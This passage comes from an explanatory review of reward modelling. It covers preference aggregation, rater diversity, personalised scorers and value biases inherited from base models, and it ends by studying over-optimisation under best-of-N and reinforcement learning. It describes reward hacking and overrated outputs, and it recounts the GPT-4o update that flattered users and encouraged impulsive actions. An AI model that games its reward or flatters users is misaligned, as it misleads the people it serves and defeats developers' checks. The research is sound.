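Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters disagree, a reward model trained on their pooled comparisons ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the probability that a rater prefers it, averaged over the responses it could be compared with. The result follows because a Bradley–Terry fit matches each response's predicted wins to its actual wins, and predicted wins rise with the score.

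A third response can therefore change the order of the other two. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. The fitted margin of about 0.3 between them predicts that 58 per cent of raters prefer B to A, but only 40 per cent do. Without C in the comparisons, A would come first.

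B could win even when both the majority and the average strength of preference favour A. If the larger group values A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the smaller group values them at 0, 1 and 0.5, the averages are 6, 1 and 0.2. The averages and the majority's choices on every pair both rank A first, B second and C third, but training puts B first.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the larger group falsely labelled C as better than B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win.

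These results assume unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a scorer that can give any response any score. Real training meets none of these conditions, so reward models in practice tend to follow the Borda count but do not match it exactly. This tendency is harmless if raters' departures from the average are independent of one another and follow the same distribution for every response, since the learned order then matches the order of average strength. Pell Grant answers do not meet this condition, because opinions about them vary much more than opinions about, say, an answer on application deadlines.

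A better training formula cannot solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pairwise choices alone, however many are collected, are not always enough to rank answers by how much raters value them on average. If each rater always picks the answer they value more, the 40 per cent who prefer B produce the same labels whether they prefer it by 10 units or by 0.1.

### Whether strengths can be compared between people

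An economist might object that the 1 and the 10 in the first example are meaningless, because there is no common scale for comparing how much two people care. On this view, a developer who counts votes at least avoids inventing such a scale.

Counting votes also involves a comparison between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count replaces each rater's valuation of a response with its percentile among that rater's valuations of all responses. So someone who finds every answer about equally good gets as much influence as someone whose education depends on the choice. A developer can also judge some stakes from their consequences, without measuring anyone's feelings, since missing out on college does more harm than reading an unwanted paragraph.

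Choices carry some information about how strongly people prefer one response if people are less consistent when they care less. Suppose each rater in the first example follows the Bradley–Terry formula. Those who prefer A by 1 unit would pick it 73 per cent of the time, and those who prefer B by 10 units would pick B almost always, so B would win 56 per cent of the labels. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that many repeated choices by one person would reveal the strength of that person's preferences, but that a pool of unidentified raters, who may each contribute a single comparison, does not allow this. Consistency is also an imperfect sign of how much people care, as the earlier typo example showed.

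Developers could ask raters how strongly they feel, but this might reward exaggeration. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that following whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. That danger is a good reason not to treat the average strength of preferences as the correct answer, but it does not make counting votes neutral.

### Who the raters are

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers encouraged controversial ones. In each conversation, they rated up to four responses to their first message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider records how strongly a participant prefers one response to another, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it adds noise and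 that ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings.

Unlike most preference datasets, PRISM links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Its participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) note in *PLURAL* that over 40 per cent came from the United States or Britain.

To see whether the choice of raters matters, Kirk and colleagues let different panels of Americans pick one model for everybody. Panels of 100 men tended to pick models that suited the population less well than those picked by representative panels. Panels of 100 white people picked models that suited the population slightly better on average than the representative panels' choices but suited people who were not white less well, so a developer who checked only the average would have preferred the all-white panels.

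No panel could have pleased most people, because even the most popular model was the favourite of only 45 per cent of the Americans who saw it alongside up to three others. That still indicates a shared preference, since chance would give 25 per cent with four options.

Recruiting more evenly does not by itself give groups equal influence on a pooled score. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses votes on 15 chatbots collected by the HUMAINE project. HUMAINE recruited participants by age, ethnicity and politics, but the largest ethnic group cast 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392. A reward model fitted to all these votes would mostly reflect the largest group wherever the groups disagree.

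### Differences between groups and countries

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), the HUMAINE project's report, covers 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain and 28 models. Each participant talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns, then compared them. Age made the largest difference to the rankings. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. Between the same age groups in Britain, it fell from second to tenth.

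Part of this may come from what people talk about, since a model can rank lower with older users if they ask about things it handles badly. Ranks also exaggerate small differences, and Petrova and colleagues could not reliably separate many of the lower-ranked models. But both problems affect the ethnic and political comparisons too, so they don't easily explain why age stands out.

PRISM shows larger changes in rank between regions. The 7-billion-parameter Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and Mistral's model of the same size ranked seven places higher in Africa. The regional samples were much smaller, and Kirk and colleagues found that with only 100 people the ranking of the top ten models was mostly noise.

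Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, removed the differences in topic by giving everyone the same 20 everyday prompts. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each prompt, participants picked one of four responses, which the researchers had written to contrast traditional with secular values and self-expression with security. Preferences varied widely within every country, so a separate reward model for each country would still average over deep disagreements.

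The same study found that language models give raters too narrow a range of answers, a problem that better recruitment cannot fix. When 21 models answered the prompts in English, their answers leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41 per cent of participants' preferences. If a grieving user wants a reply that draws on their faith but the models write four secular condolences, the user can only pick the best of those, and the label will wrongly suggest that they prefer secular comfort.

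A sample of four responses from one model included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time. Asking the model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised this to 60 per cent. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons. The survey probably overstates how much values matter in ordinary use, because the researchers designed its responses to differ in values, but it shows that raters can't express a preference for kinds of responses they are never shown.

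Instead of recruiting raters, Agarwal and colleagues used language models to turn survey answers from 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 preference pairs. A simple classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from 78 per cent of the time using these pairs, compared with 89 per cent using the original answers and 20 per cent by chance, so the pairs preserve much of the difference between countries. But the people surveyed did not choose between the responses themselves, so each label is a language model's prediction of what the respondent would have chosen.

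### Whose opinions existing reward models match

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models with opinion surveys. Seven open models scored every possible answer to 493 questions from American surveys. Elle converted the scores into percentages and measured how close they came to the answers of 60 social groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but their rankings of which groups they matched best were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Prompts that asked for a particular group's perspective did not reliably move the scores towards that group's answers.

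This is weaker evidence of favouritism than it seems. A reward model that barely distinguishes the answers gives each a similar percentage, so its results will look close to those of any group whose members are evenly divided. Groups whose members mostly agree would then rank low for every model, whatever the models had learned about them. The seven models are also old, and none belongs to the Skywork-V2 series.

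### Scores that include a spread

A reward model can represent disagreement by predicting two numbers for each response, a mean r and a spread s. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced this in 2023, with the formula

P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ turns its input into a probability using a normal distribution. They also tried a version that predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores.

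They tested both on Anthropic's data, in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The test used "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 25.1 per cent of these prompts. The version with several fixed scores did so on 13.4 per cent when the researchers judged each response by the bottom 1 per cent of its predicted scores instead of the average. This cautious rule penalises harmful answers because they did well on one criterion and badly on the other. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, two percentage points below the ordinary model's.

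Pairwise labels do not fix the spread, however. A 76 to 24 split fits means of 1 and 0 with spreads of 1, and equally well means of 10 and 0 with spreads of 10. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, published in May, add two labels per response that record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If z₁ and z₂ are the values that Φ turns into the probabilities of passing the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, then

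s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

If the thresholds are −1 and 1, a response with an 84 per cent chance of passing the lower one and a 16 per cent chance of passing the higher one has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If the chances are 69 and 31 per cent, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2.

Fang and colleagues trained small Llama models on datasets with several human votes per pair. With NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, the results for a three-billion-parameter model were:

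| Reward model | RewardBench | Arena votes in PPE |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Mean and spread, no thresholds | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and spread, two thresholds | 79.9–83.8% | 61.4–63.0% |

Predicting a spread brought no improvement until the researchers added the threshold labels. Those labels came from a Skywork reward model or DeepSeek's language models rather than from people, so some of the improvement may come from a small model learning from a stronger one. The spread therefore also partly reflects how another model's scores vary, which may not match how much people disagree.

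A developer who knows the spread still has to decide what to do with it. In the bread example, a cautious rule would favour a simple tip that everyone finds acceptable over a chemistry lesson that half of them love. That may be the right choice when a chatbot has no information about its user, but the wrong one when the user is a baker.

### Scores for one person

A personalised reward model takes a description of the user u as a third input and returns r(x, y, u). The description may contain demographic details, earlier conversations or some of the user's past choices.

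Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can tell what suits a particular person. They began with real users' questions and a list of points that each user wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that addressed the points and one that deliberately avoided them, for 2,830 questions in three fields:

| Scorer | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
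| Gemini 3 Flash, as a judge | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| InternLM2 7B, single score | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, trained for this test | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| GPO, personalised | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| VPL, personalised | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| SynthesizeMe, personalised | 60.0% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| PAL, personalised | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |

The last five rows share the same Llama base model. Two of the personalised methods beat the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by 6 to 10 points on lifestyle and society, but none gained more than a point on the arts. The benchmark has only one question per user, which puts methods that learn from a person's repeated choices at a disadvantage.

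The best scorers in the table never received any information about the user, so their scores can't reflect personal fit. Ma and colleagues suggest that most people would want many of the points these users wanted. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general, with human ratings for helpfulness of 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 against 4.9 to 5.0. An accuracy of 76 per cent therefore overstates how well the best scorer predicts individual tastes. The users also didn't choose between the answers.

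In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had language models write a generic answer and one personalised with facts about a real user. Three annotators then rated their preference between the two on a five-point scale. They judged the personalised answer no better in 54.6 per cent of cases. Scores from reward models trained on these ratings had a Spearman rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the annotators' ratings, and the best language model judge reached about 0.37.

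The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at 0.325, which limits how well any scorer could predict them. If each rating is a shared opinion plus independent noise, a scorer that matched the shared opinion exactly would correlate at about 0.57 with one annotator and 0.77 with the average of three. The reward models fell well short of both figures, but they were small, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and were trained on about 1,100 judgements.

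The annotators were also guessing what would suit somebody else. A correlation of 0.3 therefore measures how well a model predicts outsiders' opinions of personalised answers. The correlation with the users' own opinions could be higher or lower.

### Values inherited from the starting model

Two reward models trained on the same raters' preferences can still reward different values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (January 2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues traced such differences to the language models that developers build reward models from.

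Their method scores every token in the model's vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This ranks all the tokens without sampling responses. In earlier work, several of the same researchers had found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

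In a larger test, they gave ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. To keep the computation manageable, they scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to classify language. One dictionary separates words about individual goals ("agency", such as *success* and *skills*) from words about relationships ("communion", such as *friends* and *love*).

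As answers to "the best thing", agency words ranked higher in the Llama-based models than in the Gemma-based ones, and communion words ranked lower. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing", which suggests that the scores reflect values and not just how common the words are. The average rankings in the two families were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If both sets of rankings were bell-shaped, a random ranking from the higher set would be higher than a random ranking from the lower set about 61 per cent of the time, so the two families overlap a great deal. Even in the Llama-based models, the ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words (3.7 on average) than agency words (2.3). The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

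The other dictionary covers five moral themes, and its results are harder to interpret. The Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher as answers to questions about both the best thing and the worst thing, so they may just favour those words.

The difference already existed in the language models. Christian and colleagues ranked 82 nouns by how likely Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B were to give them as answers, and found the same split. It also appeared in the versions that had only learned to predict text, before any training on instructions or preferences. To compare the models over all their shared tokens, the researchers calculated

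½(p + q)(log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. The first factor keeps tokens that neither model would ever write from dominating the result. "Freedom" came top of about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" came second from bottom, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they tried, and the gap generally grew with model size.

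Next they trained their own reward models, with identical data and settings for each starting model. On Skywork's older collection of 77,000 pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. They also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection. More data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 pairs seemed enough to remove most of it. The choice of collection made little difference.

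A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion even more than the one built on Gemma, and its gap with the others remained after training on 100,000 pairs. Two existing reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, their developers had used a training method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write, which may also preserve its values.

These experiments used models of two to three billion parameters and LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Training all the weights might erase more of what the model started with. None of the ten public models was trained on anywhere near the 26 million preference pairs used for Skywork-V2, so the results don't show whether the difference persists with that much data.

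### From one word to a full answer

Reward models normally score whole paragraphs, and most preference data contains nothing like a one-word answer to a grand question. Because a single word contains so little else to score, its score may depend unusually heavily on associations from the starting model. In a full answer, accuracy, relevance and tone also affect the score, and a leaning towards "freedom" might make no noticeable difference.

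Christian and colleagues offer some evidence that the pattern extends to longer answers. The earlier study had searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, up to nine in one case, and found similar tendencies. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to responses from the language model they were built on. This also shows that the starting model affects scores for full responses, though it is not evidence about values.

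Christian and colleagues expect the bias to reach chatbots trained on the scores, but they measured the scores and did not train chatbots to check. One test would be to write two equally good answers to a question such as whether to accept a job far from one's ageing parents, one stressing independence and the other family. If Llama-based and Gemma-based scorers consistently ranked such pairs differently, a developer's choice of starting model would partly determine the advice.

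## Scores when responses are selected for scoring high

Developers mostly use reward models to search for high-scoring responses, through best-of-N or reinforcement learning, rather than to compare two random responses. This search finds responses that the model overrates as well as good ones, so a reward model that matches people's preferences on ordinary pairs may not match them on the responses it selects. The seventh step in the inference is that high scores still indicate better responses after this selection.

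### Why the winner is usually overrated

Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to the question about the dense loaf, and the answers' scores and true quality are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and average quality rises linearly with score. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting the top-scoring answer with a perfect reward model would improve quality by an average of 1.77 standard deviations. If scores correlate with quality at only 0.6, the expected gain is 0.6 × 1.77 = 1.06 standard deviations.

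A correlation of 0.6 is not unusually low. Under the same assumptions, it corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of ½ + arcsin(0.6)/π, or 70 per cent. Skywork's Qwen-based 8B model achieved about the same accuracy on the Arena votes in PPE.

To see what happens to the rest of the gain, treat the score as quality plus an independent error. For a correlation of 0.6, the error must vary more than quality does, with 1.78 times the variance. If quality has a standard deviation of one point, the winner scores 2.94 points above average, of which 1.06 points are quality and 1.88 are error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule:

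gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

They call this effect "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Researchers usually express the strength of selection as a KL divergence, which measures how much the selected responses differ from the policy's usual responses. In best-of-16, a response that outscores a share u of the policy's responses becomes 16u¹⁵ times as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected responses, or log 16 − 15/16 = 1.84. For any N, the formula is log N − (N − 1)/N, and ties between responses can only lower the divergence.

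### Rare, large errors

With bell-shaped errors, more selection always improves the responses, though by less than the scores suggest. Other kinds of error can make the responses worse. Imagine a second reward model that measures quality perfectly, except that one response in 1,000 hits a blind spot and gets an enormous score whatever its quality. This table gives the expected gain in quality, in standard deviations:

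| N | KL divergence | Perfect scores | Correlation of 0.6 | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 1.74 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 1.41 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.19 |
| 4,000 | 7.29 | 3.62 | 2.17 | 0.07 |

The reward model with the blind spot has a pairwise accuracy of 99.9 per cent, and a benchmark of 1,000 pairs would contain only about two of the overrated responses. With 16 candidates, an overrated response is selected less than once in 60 selections. With 4,000, one is selected 98 per cent of the time, and the selected responses are hardly better than random ones and far worse than those chosen using the reward model that is right only 70 per cent of the time.

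Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors can have this effect. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential function as their size grows. They prove that with such errors, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and being no better than it.

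Such a policy very rarely writes responses whose scores are far too high. Suppose the starting policy's chance of scoring above t is 1/t², so that it scores above 1,000 once in a million responses. A new policy that scores above 1,000 once in a thousand responses can raise the average score by at least one point, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only about 0.006. If the chance of scoring above t were e^−t instead, making scores above 1,000 that common would take a KL divergence of about 0.99.

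Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty on KL divergence can raise quality without limit. The two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. One of them, Starling 7B, gave 16,000 Llama responses scores that roughly followed a bell curve. A targeted search for high-scoring text also found nothing extreme. The best text scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Llama was so unlikely to write this text that producing it 1 per cent of the time would take a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only 0.02 points.

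In practice, a reward model's errors are related to response quality. Reward models overrate particular features, such as confidence or length, and more of those features can make a response worse. Measurement is therefore needed to find how strongly responses can be selected by score before quality drops.

### The founding experiment

Measuring quality at many levels of selection would take a great many human labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a gold reward model, the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised a policy against each smaller model, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

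The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast over-optimisation reduces that improvement. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, then found that its predictions held up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

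Larger reward models had a lower β and reached a higher peak gold score. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved results, but training four times on the same ones did not. A policy with six billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

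Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method is a poor guide for the other. When the researchers plotted gold scores against the small models' scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, such as much longer answers.

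They also printed the best-of-N winners for a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as chosen by a tiny reward model with 12 million parameters:

| N | Winning answer | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled paragraph about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, with a description of the damage it does | 0.95 | 0.55 |

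The response selected from ten candidates gave the right answer, "sponge", but the one selected from a larger set answered "pothole". The gold model also scored "pothole" higher than "sponge", so it makes errors too, and human ratings might peak earlier or later than its scores do.

More recent reward models can show the same gap. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared a standard Bradley–Terry model with two alternatives, including the paper's own method, on 1,000 prompts with N up to 405. The Bradley–Terry model gave its own selections the highest scores of the three, but the gold model gave those selections the lowest.

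### How much selection a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more labels. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K).

The argument assumes that quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and it sets two limits on the gain. The first depends on KL divergence. A policy that chooses without knowing the rewards gets average quality, and a policy at KL divergence K from it can exceed that average by at most σ√(2K). For best-of-16 this limit is 1.92 standard deviations, slightly above the 1.77 that a perfect reward model achieves.

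The second limit comes from the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and in this model the labels give no information about any others. If a share p of responses is relevant to a given prompt, a developer can at best pick the top one of about 2pM, which gives a gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). With p at 1 per cent, 600 comparisons would limit the gain to 2.26 standard deviations, and 500 times as many (300,000) would raise that limit to 4.17, less than double.

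The paper also proves that a suitable set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of the smaller limit, even with noisy labels. It recommends that the KL budget grow with log(pM), because a smaller budget leaves information in the labels unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

Real reward models learn from features of the text, so they can score responses they have never seen. The second limit, taken literally, therefore doesn't describe them, and the share p is only a rough measure of this ability. The main evidence for the formula is thus the experiment.

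Aouad and colleagues tested reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, found the N that gave the highest gold score, and recorded the gain at that peak. This table shows how well four formulas fitted the peaks of ten reward models with 0.6 billion parameters, where 1 is a perfect fit:

| Gain grows with | R² |
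|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The square-root formula also fitted well for larger reward models (0.97 to 0.99) and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning. When random errors reversed about a third of the labels, the fit was 0.95 to 0.96.

These results show that returns to more labels diminish quickly, but they support the square root less clearly. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fits about equally well and sometimes slightly better. With accurate labels, the square root predicted significantly better for the two larger sizes. The experiment added labels by increasing the number of prompts from two to 1,000, so part of the benefit may come from more varied prompts. It tested how the gain depends on M, but not how the KL budget and the number of labels jointly limit the gain.

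### Tests with human judges

Both studies use a reward model in place of people. They can show how well a small model copies a large one when responses are selected for scoring high, but not what happens when the labels are higher for responses that people would reject on reflection. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

Stiennon and colleagues had people judge the results of milder optimisation. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using reinforcement learning against a reward model. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to those written by the original posters 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only on example summaries, the rate was 43 per cent. Some of the policies' success came from writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the largest policy's rate from about 70 per cent to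 65 per cent.

Frick and colleagues compared nine reward models. Each scored the same 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a copy of Llama to prefer each reward model's top response to another of the 16, picked at random by rank. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on fixed pairs without scoring new responses along the way. Visitors to Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies without knowing which was which:

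| Reward model used | Arena score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (original Llama) | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork 8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork 27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
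| Nemotron-4 340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

Only four of the nine reward models clearly improved the policy. The other five made no clear difference, although all nine were popular or high-scoring at the time. The best one gave a lead of only 38 points, which on Arena's scale means winning about 55 per cent of votes against the original policy. Selecting the highest-scoring of 16 responses did no obvious harm, but the experiment did not test whether people would notice a decline under stronger selection.

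### Whether pairwise accuracy predicts usefulness

A developer would like to choose a reward model by its benchmark score instead of training a policy with each candidate. This works fairly well for best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses per prompt from a Tulu policy on seven tests, mostly of mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their results on these tests, which accounts for about three-quarters of the variation. Scores on the benchmark's factuality questions were the best single predictor.

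Benchmark scores were much less closely linked to results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy against 17 reward models and averaged its results over nine tests. Before this training, the policy scored 54.1. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all led to similar results, close to the 60.3 scored by a policy trained with DPO on the preference data.

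The high-scoring reward models that started from Llama Instruct instead of Tulu did much worse. Performance also dropped when a reward model's training prompts differed from those used for reinforcement learning. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close the gap for reward models with a different starting point. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a top reward model's recipe to train one from their own policy's lineage, rather than simply download the top model.

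Frick and colleagues compared many possible predictors of the Arena results for their nine policies. Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of up to 0.77. A reward model's ability to rank whole chatbots had almost no predictive value, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena results.

With only nine policies, sampling error alone means that the true value behind a correlation of 0.77 could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Picking the best of many predictors also inflates the correlation. The researchers chose reward models that already scored well on RewardBench, so the negative result for that benchmark does not mean that inaccurate reward models are better. Malik and colleagues' 113 models covered a much wider range, where differences in accuracy are easier to detect.

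One reason accuracy matters less in reinforcement learning is that it ignores the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the variance of the scores across the responses a policy is likely to write to one prompt. If those scores are almost equal, training barely changes the policy, even if their order is perfect. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

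1 / (variance)^(1/3),

so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. A reward model also produces different variances for different policies, so no single reward model is best for all of them. In best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

One experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using ArmoRM as the gold reward model. One of the reward models used for training was a version of ArmoRM with its scores compressed, which kept the order of all responses but lowered the variance from 0.256 to 0.111. Training with this perfectly accurate model improved the gold score much more slowly than training with models that ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of the policy's own responses correctly. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, an imperfect reward model worked better than the unmodified ArmoRM.

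The imperfect reward models lost this advantage with longer training, as the gold score levelled off sooner under them and sometimes fell. The early gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, though the experiment included only a handful of reward models. High variance alone does not help if the scores are wrong. In a second experiment, a small Gemma reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and its own scores rose the most, but its low accuracy kept the gold score from rising as much.

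### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of optimisation for approval going wrong outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

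OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. Each click rates a single response, whereas the preference labels that reward models usually learn from record a choice between two. OpenAI does not explain how it turned the clicks into a reward. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

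Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery, and the company went ahead because of the users' reactions. A trial that measures whether users like a model's responses is a poor check on a model trained partly to be liked, because flattery raises both the model's score in training and its result in the trial.

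The episode is weaker evidence about over-optimisation than Gao and colleagues' curves, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier chats, and did not publish a comparison with and without the new signal. OpenAI also called its diagnosis an early assessment. A change in what the reward measured may have mattered more than how hard OpenAI optimised it.

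### Limits on KL divergence

The most common safeguard is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues trained on

score − β log(probability under the new policy / probability under the starting policy).

The penalty keeps responses close to those the reward model saw in training and stops the policy from writing the same thing every time. The policy that maximises this quantity multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(score margin/β). In the bread example, answer A scores 1.7 points higher than answer B, so the odds in favour of A are multiplied by 5.5 with β = 1 and by 30 with β = 0.5. The right value of β therefore depends on the scale of the scores, which differs between reward models.

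A KL penalty may only have the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that changing the penalty's strength did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence, and that stronger penalties only made the policy converge sooner. They also found that the penalty widened the gap between the small model's score and the gold score, but they warn that the result may depend on their settings.

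Stopping early still helps if the developer knows when to stop. In the blind-spot example, limiting KL divergence to 3.17 keeps a gain of 2.20 standard deviations, while limiting it to 7.29 keeps almost none. But the reward model's score rises throughout, so it can't show where the real gain peaks. To find the peak, a developer needs a separate measure, such as human comparisons of responses from several stages of training.

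### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. The best-of-16 example shows how much depends on whether the mistakes really are different:

| Scores used | Expected gain (standard deviations) |
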